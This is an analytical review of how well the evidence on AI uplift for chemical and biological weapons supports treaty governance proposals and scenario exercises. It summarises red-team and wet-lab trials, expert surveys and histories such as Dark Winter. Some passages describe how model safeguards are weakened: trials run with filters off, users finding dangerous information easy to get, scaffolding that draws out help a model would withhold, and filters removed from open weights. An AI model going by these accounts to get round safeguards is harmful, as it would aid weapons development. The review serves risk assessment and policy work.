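Most of these ideas need no new treaty rules. A company can check its customers, and a state can check its own reports and laboratories. Treaty members must agree before an international body can collect the information, judge a state's compliance or visit its sites. The CWC already has such a body, the OPCW, so the proposals from the OPCW's working group mostly need money and staff.

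Few of the proposals have been tested. "Analysis" in the last column means the proposal comes from written argument or expert review and no known exercise has tested it.

| Proposal | Who would act | Treaty provision touched | Consensus needed? | Exercise that tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller yearly reports on the existing forms | Each government | BWC Article V | No | VERTIC and King's College London checked what the forms would reveal |
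| Risk tiers for facilities (Bijl and colleagues) | National regulators, or a new body | BWC Articles I and IV | Only for international visits | None; analysis |
| Managed access to AI tools | Developers and governments | BWC Articles IV and X | No | Munich participants rated it but did not try it against the attacker |
| If-then thresholds (RAND) | Developers and national institutes | BWC Article IV, if made law | No | None; the idea comes from an expert workshop |
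| AI checks on a state's own reports (Smith and colleagues) | National officials | BWC Article V | No | None; analysis |
| AI monitoring of laboratories and production (Smith and colleagues) | Facilities and regulators | BWC Article IV | No | None; analysis |
| AI processing of chemical declarations | OPCW Secretariat | CWC declarations and inspections | No, but members approve the budget | None; analysis |
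| US verification system | The United States, then perhaps a treaty body | BWC Articles V and VI | Yes, for an official system | None; a political announcement |
| One-year pilot (Georgetown Security Studies Review) | Volunteer states and the support unit | BWC Article V | Only for new forms or staff duties | None; analysis |
| Graded compliance assessment (Zakaria and Naik) | A designated BWC body | BWC Articles V and X | Yes | None; analysis |
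| Science and technology advisory mechanism | BWC members | BWC Article XII, on reviewing the treaty | Yes | The trial run that ended in Trieste in 2024 |
| Wider definition of biological weapons (NTI) | BWC members | BWC Article I | Yes, for a shared understanding | None; analysis |

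## How well do the scenarios fit the evidence on what AI can do?

The scenarios behind the governance proposals depend on beliefs about AI that researchers can partly test. Four recur: that AI gives untrained people knowledge they can use, that it helps trained people design more harmful chemical or biological agents, that automation makes hands-on skill unnecessary, and that the tools spread faster than anyone can control them. The fear that a chatbot could tutor terrorists depends on the first belief. NTI's Munich scenario, in which the extremists already had virologists, depends more on the second.

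Most of the tests concern biology. Only one of the large trials also covered chemical weapons, so judgements about the chemical treaty have to rely more on expert opinion.

### Knowledge for people without training

In early 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published one of the first controlled tests. They assigned 15 red teams, groups of people who play the attacker, to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. The teams with an LLM did not write measurably more workable plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 per cent of the time. But a test with 15 teams could have detected only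 a very large effect. And although the study is good evidence about the LLMs it tested, they dated from the summer of 2023, so it is poor evidence about today's models.

Models from 2025 did much better in a test reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of hard problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

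That multiplier reflects a rise in accuracy from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, according to the critical commentary *Novice Uplift?*, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may explain part of their poor showing. On the other hand, the test was very hard, so a low score does not prove incompetence, and the novices used the tools badly. LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices working with LLMs, so some participants would have done better by submitting the LLM's answer unchanged. People will presumably get better at using LLMs with practice.

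Planning an attack takes much more than answering questions. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, tested an LLM before its release on something closer to the real task, in a study of 527 people. Participants in the chemical and biological parts had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with little money. Some planned with a search engine, some with the LLM, and some with a search engine before revising their plan with the LLM on another day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

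Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with AI and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans passed this strict test, and neither treaty covers radiological weapons. The chemical and biological plans did not pass, though their results differed in other ways.

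| Result for plans made with AI | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 90 | 94 |
| Material uplift | No | No |
| AI's instruction rated as good as an expert's | 69% | 19% |
| Experts' estimate that the weapon would be delivered | 11% (below the study's threshold) | 7% (below) |
| Experts' estimate of mass casualties | 11% (above the threshold) | 2.6% (below) |

In the chemical part, the LLM usually taught as well as an expert, but its users' plans were technically no better than those of people with a search engine. Perhaps the basic chemistry is so well documented that good teaching adds little, or perhaps the participants failed for reasons no teacher could fix. The LLM helped people revise the practical, non-scientific side of their chemical plans, though not by enough to pass the test. With about 45 people in each group and such a strict test, the study could easily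 have missed a moderate benefit. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the percentages are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

Developers also run their own small trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in tests on acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They add that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

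The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes another small trial, from November 2026. Ten novices used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. Because everyone had an AI model, the trial can't show how much AI helps. With only 20 people, it is also only weak evidence that Beam helps novices no more than Kimi K3 does.

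The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the belief about untrained people. AI gives them correct answers to questions they could not otherwise answer, but the larger public trials have not shown that it lets them write a materially better plan for a chemical or biological attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A small group in a scenario would probably be more realistic if it included someone who had dropped out of a biology degree.

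### Help for people who already have training

The Spiez demonstration, in which drug designers used their own software to propose toxic molecules, made it plausible that AI could help experts find new agents. Testing this properly would mean asking weapons scientists to develop weapons, so the evidence is mainly expert opinion and indirect signs from ordinary research.

The fullest survey of opinion on both chemical and biological weapons was published by VCDNP in September 2025. Natasha Bajema and Mara Zarka spent a year on interviews, a survey and a workshop, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and asked what AI might change over the next five to ten years. The survey had about 150 questions covering every stage from research to delivery, and respondents answered only those in their own field. Most core questions drew 29 to 53 answers on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on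 chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies.

| Subject | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Strong consensus that AI can help predict toxicity and design new agents | Majority agreed that AI can help design or alter pathogens if good data exist |
| Production | AI can improve processes, but automating most stages is an overstatement | AI and automation are a major help, especially to well-funded programmes |
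| Who gains most | People with some training in chemistry | Scientists who lack weapons experience, and state programmes |
| Main remaining obstacles | Practical skill, safe handling and getting materials | Practical skill, laboratory testing and the unpredictability of living things |
| False information | Strong consensus that AI makes it worse | Overwhelming consensus that AI makes it worse |

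Respondents called AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Bajema and Zarka describe AI's benefits to chemical weapons development as incremental, mainly because the old agents already work, so a weapons programme has little reason to invent new ones. Making and handling a toxic chemical also remain difficult and dangerous, whether a person or an AI designed it.

This reasoning fits an army or a terrorist group better than an assassin. Someone who wants to kill one person and deny it has a reason to prefer an unfamiliar poison, as the frog toxin case suggests, and needs very little of it. Bajema and Zarka themselves report a shift in both fields from battlefield use towards targeted killings. AI's contribution could be incremental for most chemical weapons and still matter a good deal for targeted killings, the use that the CWC's inspectors are least likely to detect.

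The survey has other limits. As few as 17 people answered some chemical questions, so one or two well-informed dissenters could be right and barely affect the results. The published overview describes agreement in phrases such as "strong consensus" rather than percentages, so it is hard to tell a bare majority from near-unanimity. The survey also records only what people thought in 2025.

AI has improved since then, and several results from ordinary science suggest that it can now help experts more. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine procedure for copying DNA that made it 79 times as efficient. By August 2026 the chair of the BWC Working Group was telling delegates about viruses that researchers had designed with AI. Both results came from legitimate laboratories with skilled staff.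 They show that AI can improve on what trained people do, which is the part of the belief that was most in doubt.

Tests of the models' knowledge partly support this. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a method that exam boards use to identify which questions separate strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many of the biology tasks set for AI no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real dangers, though that expectation is itself a theory.

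In October 2026 the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found that models were answering biology questions better but still had trouble designing a ring of DNA from start to finish. Biologists do this routinely, so the limitation matters less to them than to a beginner.

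There is also some evidence that trained people ask for this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The same research can have peaceful purposes, so these cases don't prove that weapons programmes existed, but they do suggest that scenario writers are right to consider scientists as well as amateurs.

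AI probably helps experts design and test things faster, and state programmes and small groups with real scientists stand to gain most. There is much weaker support for the claim that they would end up with a more dangerous weapon. A design still has to go through laboratory testing, production and delivery.

### Hands-on skill and automation

Respondents to VCDNP's survey put great weight on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A technician may know that a culture looks unhealthy without being able to explain why. If such skill is essential and AI can't teach it, a chatbot is much less dangerous than its exam results suggest.

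Brent and McKelvey (2025), both of RAND, dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They use the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses, to work out which elements of a technical project words can convey. They then questioned three models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure for recovering a live virus.

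The bomb-maker's success is a good reason not to say that amateurs can never do such things. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemistry for a bomb may be a poor guide to work with viruses. The conversations with the models have a different weakness, because the authors judged the instructions but no novice followed them. Brent and McKelvey make a good case that words can convey more of the skill than specialists assume, but only laboratory tests can show how much more.

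A non-profit called Active Site had already run that experiment in the summer of 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, explains that the question was pressing because an OpenAI model had by then outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best LLMs available, with the developers' safety filters off. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus.

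Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. But the group with LLMs had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

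The upper end of that range is the most useful number in the study. It makes an enormous effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but does not rule out one large enough to worry a security official. The finding of "no significant difference" is much less informative because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

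Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with proven forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Hong and colleagues quote forecasts of 27 per cent with LLMs and 12 per cent without. Nearly all the forecasters underestimated how hard the work would be for a beginner, with or without AI.

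Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video can show how to hold a flask. Over the weeks, participants with LLMs lost confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) suggest a different explanation for the same trial's results, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the LLMs. They concentrated on the task of assembling DNA, where participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people with LLMs as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished, so poor manual skill seemed to be the cause.

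The notebooks were evidence against this. Many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original count. The LLMs had often given bad advice on a problem that needed no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

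The 41 per cent figure probably overstates how well everyone else would do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful workers. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial weaker evidence that the need for hands-on skill will keep novices out. Part of the barrier in 2025 was that the LLMs were wrong, and developers have been fixing that. It is reasonable to expect that a repeat of the trial with current models would find more uplift, though how much more is uncertain. The participants also didn't have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, two large problems that a real attacker would face.

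The novices did everything by hand, so none of this tests automation. The belief that machines will make skill unnecessary has the least direct evidence of the four. LLM-driven systems have planned and carried out physical experiments, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, but specialists built those systems. The experts surveyed by VCDNP thought that automated laboratories lower some barriers in biology, but that safety requirements and the variability of living things limit the effect. They thought automated chemistry lags behind and, like the scientists in Trieste, expected automation to create a need for new skills.

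The Active Site trial could test the belief by adding a third group, whose members would have an LLM and an account with an automated laboratory but would do no lab work by hand. No known study has done this, so a scenario in which a lone amateur types a request and robots do the rest describes something that might become possible but that nobody has demonstrated. The belief is more plausible for a well-funded state programme, but such a programme can hire technicians anyway. For a small group that has to rent the machines, much depends on whether the laboratory checks its customers.

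### Do the tools spread faster than the controls?

Developers of LLMs control biological misuse mainly by training models to refuse dangerous requests, running separate filters over conversations, and deciding who may use a version with fewer limits. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, are an example of this last method, known as managed access. Both are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

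It is harder to establish how well such controls work than whether they exist. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the safeguards on the models. That is a bad result for the safeguards of 2025, although it rests on participants' impressions, and a safeguard that blocked every question a biology student might ask would also be useless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that software built around a model, which lets it plan and use other tools, can sometimes provide help that the model alone would withhold. Testing only the model may therefore miss part of the problem.

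Some safeguards have worked. When the radiological plans in Amazon's study crossed the threshold, the company retrained the model and updated its filters. It then repeated the test, and the uplift fell below the threshold before release. This resembles the if-then rule that experts proposed in Paris, though only one firm carried it out. Anthropic noticed the five scientists and blocked the conversations, but Gounder stresses that it did so voluntarily. Nobody outside the companies can know how many similar cases Anthropic or its competitors missed.

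All these controls depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Anybody with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer can't check who is using the model or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove the filters. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed ones.

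This puts a time limit on managed access. Suppose a closed model gains a worrying ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in August. Checking the closed model's users would then delay wider access to that ability by seven months. The delay can be well worth having if governments use it, for instance to make DNA suppliers check their orders. For general-purpose LLMs, checks on users would remain a safeguard only as long as every capable developer took part, so the Munich participants' favourite option may not be the lasting safeguard they imagined.

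Open-weight models also affect how developers judge their own products. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to measure how much risk releasing Beam would add to that from models already available. That is sensible for one release, but if every developer does the same, each new model can pass if it is only slightly more helpful than the last. Five releases that each raise a novice's chance of success by four percentage points would all look harmless, but together they would raise it by 20 points. A fixed comparison with people who have no AI, like the one in Active Site's trial, avoids this problem.

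The belief that tools outrun controls is therefore largely right for general-purpose LLMs, and it matters most for small groups. A state can train or adapt its own model, so controls on other people's products would not stop it. A small group has to rely on the models available to it, and for now the closed models with safeguards are somewhat better than the open ones without them. Publishing a model does not weaken controls on physical things, such as DNA orders and laboratory services, and these become more important as controls on software weaken.

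### What experts think the danger adds up to

The trials measure parts of the problem, but none measures the chance of a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports estimates of that chance from 272 experts, covering the five years to late 2030. The experts considered two assumptions about policy. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI's risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

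The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent under business as usual and 12 per cent with pragmatic mitigations. Twenty-seven per cent of them named this risk among their top three concerns, more than named any other.

These figures cover catastrophes caused by malicious software, autonomous weapons and explosives as well as by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, so a wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody could qualify. The share due to the weapons that the two treaties ban cannot be separated from the study's results, and it would be wrong to quote 21 per cent in a BWC meeting as the risk from those weapons alone.

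The panel may also have been more worried than most people who know the subject. Experts rated only the risks in their own areas, with 34 to 163 rating each one, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks are likely to take those risks seriously. The study acknowledges both points and adds that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than good general forecasters do.

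These experts thought that affordable measures would cut the risk from 21 to 12 per cent, a fall of a little over two fifths. But the survey did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined checks on DNA orders while another imagined better passwords. VCDNP asked its respondents about particular stages of particular weapons and got much more cautious answers, which suggests that this survey's large numbers are partly due to its broad question. A treaty delegate deciding between managed access and better laboratory checks would learn more from a survey with separate questions on each measure for each kind of weapon and attacker.

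## How far can these exercises be trusted, and do they change policy?

Most scenario exercises present the danger as a story, without the numerical estimates that expert surveys provide. A story can persuade a minister who would never read a table of percentages. This is useful when the minister has been neglecting a real danger, but harmful when the story makes an unlikely event seem imminent and misdirects spending.

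### From the probable to the possible

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) use "futurethink" for the habit of using fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies will do. The traditional approach to risk estimates how likely and how harmful each event is, then puts money where it prevents the most expected harm. This approach works badly when nobody knows the probabilities. People also round small probabilities down to zero, as American agencies did before September 2001 when they ignored warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons.

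Planners may then switch to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, in which they set probabilities aside and consider how bad an event would be. Montgomery and Nelson partly support this, since it includes dangers that the usual calculation leaves out. But people who have spent a day on a scenario will form an impression of how likely it is, even if nobody asks them to. They tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that are easy to picture, and to judge every later scenario against the first one they heard. Frightened people may stop considering probability at all.

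Montgomery and Nelson take an example from the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

The paper explains the danger, but most of its evidence comes from general research on judgement and from famous episodes in American policy. Montgomery and Nelson don't compare officials who attended an exercise with similar officials who didn't, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

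### Why details persuade

The clearest of these errors is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than the same story with fewer details. The table builds a scenario about the BWC one detail at a time, with invented probabilities for the next ten years.

| What the story includes | Chance of this step, given the steps above | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
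| One state accuses another of a biological attack | 20% | 20% |
| The main evidence is an AI model's analysis | 30% | 6% |
| The company refuses to let the accused state examine the model | 50% | 3% |
| A leaked email shows that the company doubted its own result | 10% | 0.3% |

The full story can't be more likely than its first line, because the first line is true whenever the full story is. With these numbers, the full story is about 67 times less likely. Many readers would still find it more convincing, because it has a culprit and a reason for each event.

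A detailed story can still inform an official's estimate of how likely an event is. An official who had put the chance of an accusation at 10 per cent, because no route to one came to mind, might sensibly raise it to 20 per cent after reading the story. It would be a mistake to assign that 20 per cent to the story itself and write rules about company emails. A procedure for disputing any laboratory evidence would be useful in far more of the futures that include an accusation.

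### A president and a novel

The best-known case of fiction influencing policy on biological weapons is Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event*, published in late 1997. In it, a deranged scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus. President Bill Clinton read it within months.

*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a history of the Clinton administration's policy, traces how this happened. The geneticist Craig Venter recommended the book to Clinton at a private gathering that December. Clinton then asked senior officials what they thought, and John Hamre at the Pentagon called the scenario "theoretically plausible". Preston had received help from people in or close to the government who already worried about such attacks, including Richard Danzig, a defence official. The novel was therefore partly repeating the experts' fears that it seemed to confirm. Danzig later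 wrote, as quoted by Montgomery and Nelson, that even good scenarios leave a need for ways to cope with uncertainty.

Virologists were less impressed than Hamre. C. J. Peters, a leading specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said of the fictional virus, "No way in hell it would work", according to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998).

In March 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism adviser, ran a secret tabletop exercise on another engineered virus for about forty senior officials. Clarke's superior had advised frightening Cabinet members into taking an interest. According to Wright, nobody at the exercise considered whether terrorists could make or use such a virus. The exercise did usefully show the officials that they had little idea how to identify the disease or who should impose a quarantine.

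On 10 April 1998 Clinton met seven outside experts, who proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of medicines and vaccines. TIME reports that in October he signed a budget with about $51 million for the stockpile. Barbara Rosenberg was the only expert to press for a stronger BWC, and Wright found that this message made little impression.

Clinton's own account suggests that a thriller, *The Cobra Event*, was only one of several influences behind the national stockpile. In Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he agreed that the novel had made an impression, especially because its sources seemed credible. But he also mentioned the Tokyo subway attack, the Oklahoma City bombing, the size of the Soviet weapons programmes and briefings from scientists, and said he had been asking officials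 to think about the problem for years. The novel probably made an existing worry more vivid and gave officials something to talk about, but nobody can say how much it added to the budget.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, about a dozen prominent Americans, most of them former senior officials, met at an air force base near Washington and acted as the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account, describes three meetings covering 13 days of the scenario, in which the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that near the end there were about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine was running out. Projections showed as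 many as three million infected and one million dead.

Those projections depended heavily on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* reports that J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, disputed this. He said patients rarely infected more than two or three people because they were usually too ill to leave their beds by the time they became infectious. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

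The difference between infecting three people and infecting ten grows with every round of infection. If 1,000 people have the disease, the third round brings 27,000 new cases when each patient infects three others, and a million when each infects ten. A smaller difference also matters. In *Estimates of cumulative total smallpox cases after 365 days without any interventions*, a table in a CDC journal, 1,000 initial infections lead to about 21,000 cases after 90 days if each patient infects 1.5 others, and about 448,000 if each infects three. After a year the higher rate gives 77 trillion cases, thousands of times the world's population, because the calculation doesn't limit how many people can be infected.

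The organisers had some evidence from European outbreaks, in which they said a patient could infect 10 to 20 people. A patient in a German hospital in 1970 started an outbreak that made 19 others ill, and 99 people fell ill in Poland in 1963 after a traveller's disease went unrecognised for weeks. Ten infections per patient was therefore possible, but it was a poor guide to a typical outbreak.

Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, a history of emergency planning in global health, explains how the designers of Dark Winter chose the exercise's transmission rate. They studied 34 European outbreaks and modelled the exercise on one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) adds that the exercise ignored the social conditions in which the Yugoslav epidemic had spread. The real epidemic also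 ended very differently from the simulated one. Yugoslavia stopped it at about 175 cases through quarantine and mass vaccination.

No decision open to the players in Dark Winter could have prevented disaster, which limits what anyone can learn from their choices.

### What followed from Dark Winter

The organisers wanted to influence policy, and Lakoff reports that they used a video to brief Vice President Dick Cheney, the homeland security chief Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress. A committee chairman who watched it asked how the players had got the outbreak under control, and learned that they hadn't. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, mentioned the exercise several times.

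The government later planned to offer smallpox vaccine to 10.5 million people in phases. Lane preferred to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers first, and then the contacts of anyone who caught the disease. Only about 40,000 civilian health workers took the vaccine in 2003, close to the number Lane had wanted to start with.

Dark Winter's influence on that plan is hard to separate from other causes. Within four months of the exercise, al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, and someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, killing five people. These events would have changed American policy even without the exercise. The CDC had also ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine before the players met.

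The table separates what the evidence establishes in the two cases from what people have inferred.

| Claim | Best evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cobra Event* impressed Clinton | Clinton's interview and memoir | Documented |
| The novel led to the April 1998 meeting | A scholar's later account, quoted by TIME | Plausible, but officials were already pressing for action |
| The novel created the national stockpile | The order of events | Not shown; real attacks and expert advice also contributed |
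| Dark Winter reached senior policymakers | Briefings to Cheney, Ridge and Congress | Documented |
| Dark Winter produced the vaccination plan | Rumsfeld's references to it | A contribution at most, because the anthrax letters came first |

The exercises' influence on priorities may matter more than their effect on any one budget. Paul Pillar, then deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Wright that emergency exercises in the late 1990s always featured chemical or biological weapons and never conventional ones. Pillar thought this focus on the worst case took money from general counterterrorism work. The hijackers of September 2001 used airliners. The anthrax letters show that the worry about biological weapons was reasonable, but a more varied programme would have prepared officials for both kinds of attack.

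### Who designs, pays and plays

Lakoff writes that the organisers of Dark Winter chose its players partly because current officials would find them credible. That is a sensible way to choose witnesses for Congress, but an organiser who wanted to find out whether the scenario was wrong would do better to invite someone like Lane.

The same few people keep appearing in these events. Hamre, who had judged the novel plausible, came up with the idea for Dark Winter. Jerome Hauer attended the 1998 meeting with Clinton and later played the head of the federal emergency agency. Judith Miller, who interviewed Clinton about the novel, played a reporter. Nunn had co-founded NTI a few months before playing the president, and NTI went on to run the Munich exercises. They may all have been right, but their agreement adds little new evidence because they had been discussing the same fear for years.

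Some also had money at stake. One of the seven experts who met Clinton was vice president of a company seeking work on smallpox vaccine. Venter argued for federal spending on gene sequencing, his own field. Non-profit sponsors have interests too, since they need to show donors that their subject is urgent. In 2005 private funders paid $250,000 for a similar exercise, which Tara O'Toole, one of Dark Winter's designers, helped run for Madeleine Albright and 11 senior Europeans. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the players heard warnings of 660,000 potential victims, and O'Toole called the scenario "very conservative" because it could have been much worse. Readers need to know how a scenario compares with the most likely one, since almost any scenario is conservative beside the worst imaginable one.

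The countries represented in an exercise affect which questions come up. In Dark Winter, smallpox reached 15 other countries, but everyone who played an official was American, so no player could demand vaccine on those countries' behalf. An exercise on AI and the BWC has the same weakness if all its players come from countries that build the AI tools. They will tend to see restricted access as a safety measure, while a diplomat whose country has been refused export licences may see it as a broken promise under Article X. If organisers first hear this objection when they present their recommendations in Geneva, it is too late to examine it in the exercise.

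### What a published scenario gives away

Publishing a scenario lets others check its assumptions, but it may also inform an attacker. The obvious risk is technical detail, such as a workable method or a way past a supplier's checks. Gaps in procedure can be sensitive too. A guilty government that reads that investigators need three weeks to reach a certain region learns how long it has to remove the evidence.

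Publicity can also spread the basic idea. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later recovered from a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. In November 1997, the US defence secretary held up a bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. Wright points out that this wildly overstated the effect and left out the difficulties. Zawahiri didn't name a particular broadcast or exercise, but his memo is a good reason not to exaggerate how easy such weapons are to make.

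Most exercises about treaties need very little technical detail. Players deciding whether to support an investigation need to know that the evidence is ambiguous and how confident the laboratory is, but not what an attacker did to make it ambiguous. An organiser can therefore test each detail by asking whether removing it would change anyone's decision. The public report can give the decisions and the non-technical assumptions, and responsible officials can receive the sensitive gaps privately. However, outsiders can't correct assumptions that are withheld from them.

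### What survives a bad assumption

Defenders of exercises reply that critics judge them by the wrong standard. They say a scenario doesn't have to be likely, because the purpose is to learn what people would do in it. Montgomery and Nelson largely accept this, and credit Dark Winter with revealing how few options policymakers had and how little spare capacity hospitals had.

The reply works for only some findings. In Dark Winter, a governor and the president's advisers argued about who controlled the National Guard. That confusion would matter in an outbreak of 500 cases as well as one of 500,000, so Lane's criticism doesn't affect this finding. It does undermine the conclusion that vaccine stocks would run out within two weeks, which depends on how fast the disease spreads. The national stockpile had too little vaccine to cover the population, but a small outbreak would not have needed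 that much.

The same distinction applies to exercises about AI. If two ministries each expect the other to answer a company's warning about a suspicious customer, they need to fix that regardless of what AI can do. But a recommendation to restrict a type of tool depends on how much help the tool gives.

### When caution misleads

Expecting little change in AI has recently been a mistake, though critics of vivid scenarios sometimes write as if it were the sober choice. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

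| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

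Todd also looked at *AI 2027*, a detailed story about extremely fast progress that many readers took for science fiction. It has been one of the more accurate predictions, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace, so vividness alone is not a reason to distrust a scenario.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and forecasters did better in other selections. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for 2025 were mostly close, although they were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Both sets of results mainly concern what AI can do in tests. Cautious forecasters did well on wider effects, and most were right to expect no large change in employment or economic growth by now. Forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial were too high rather than too low, as far fewer novices succeeded than forecasters expected.

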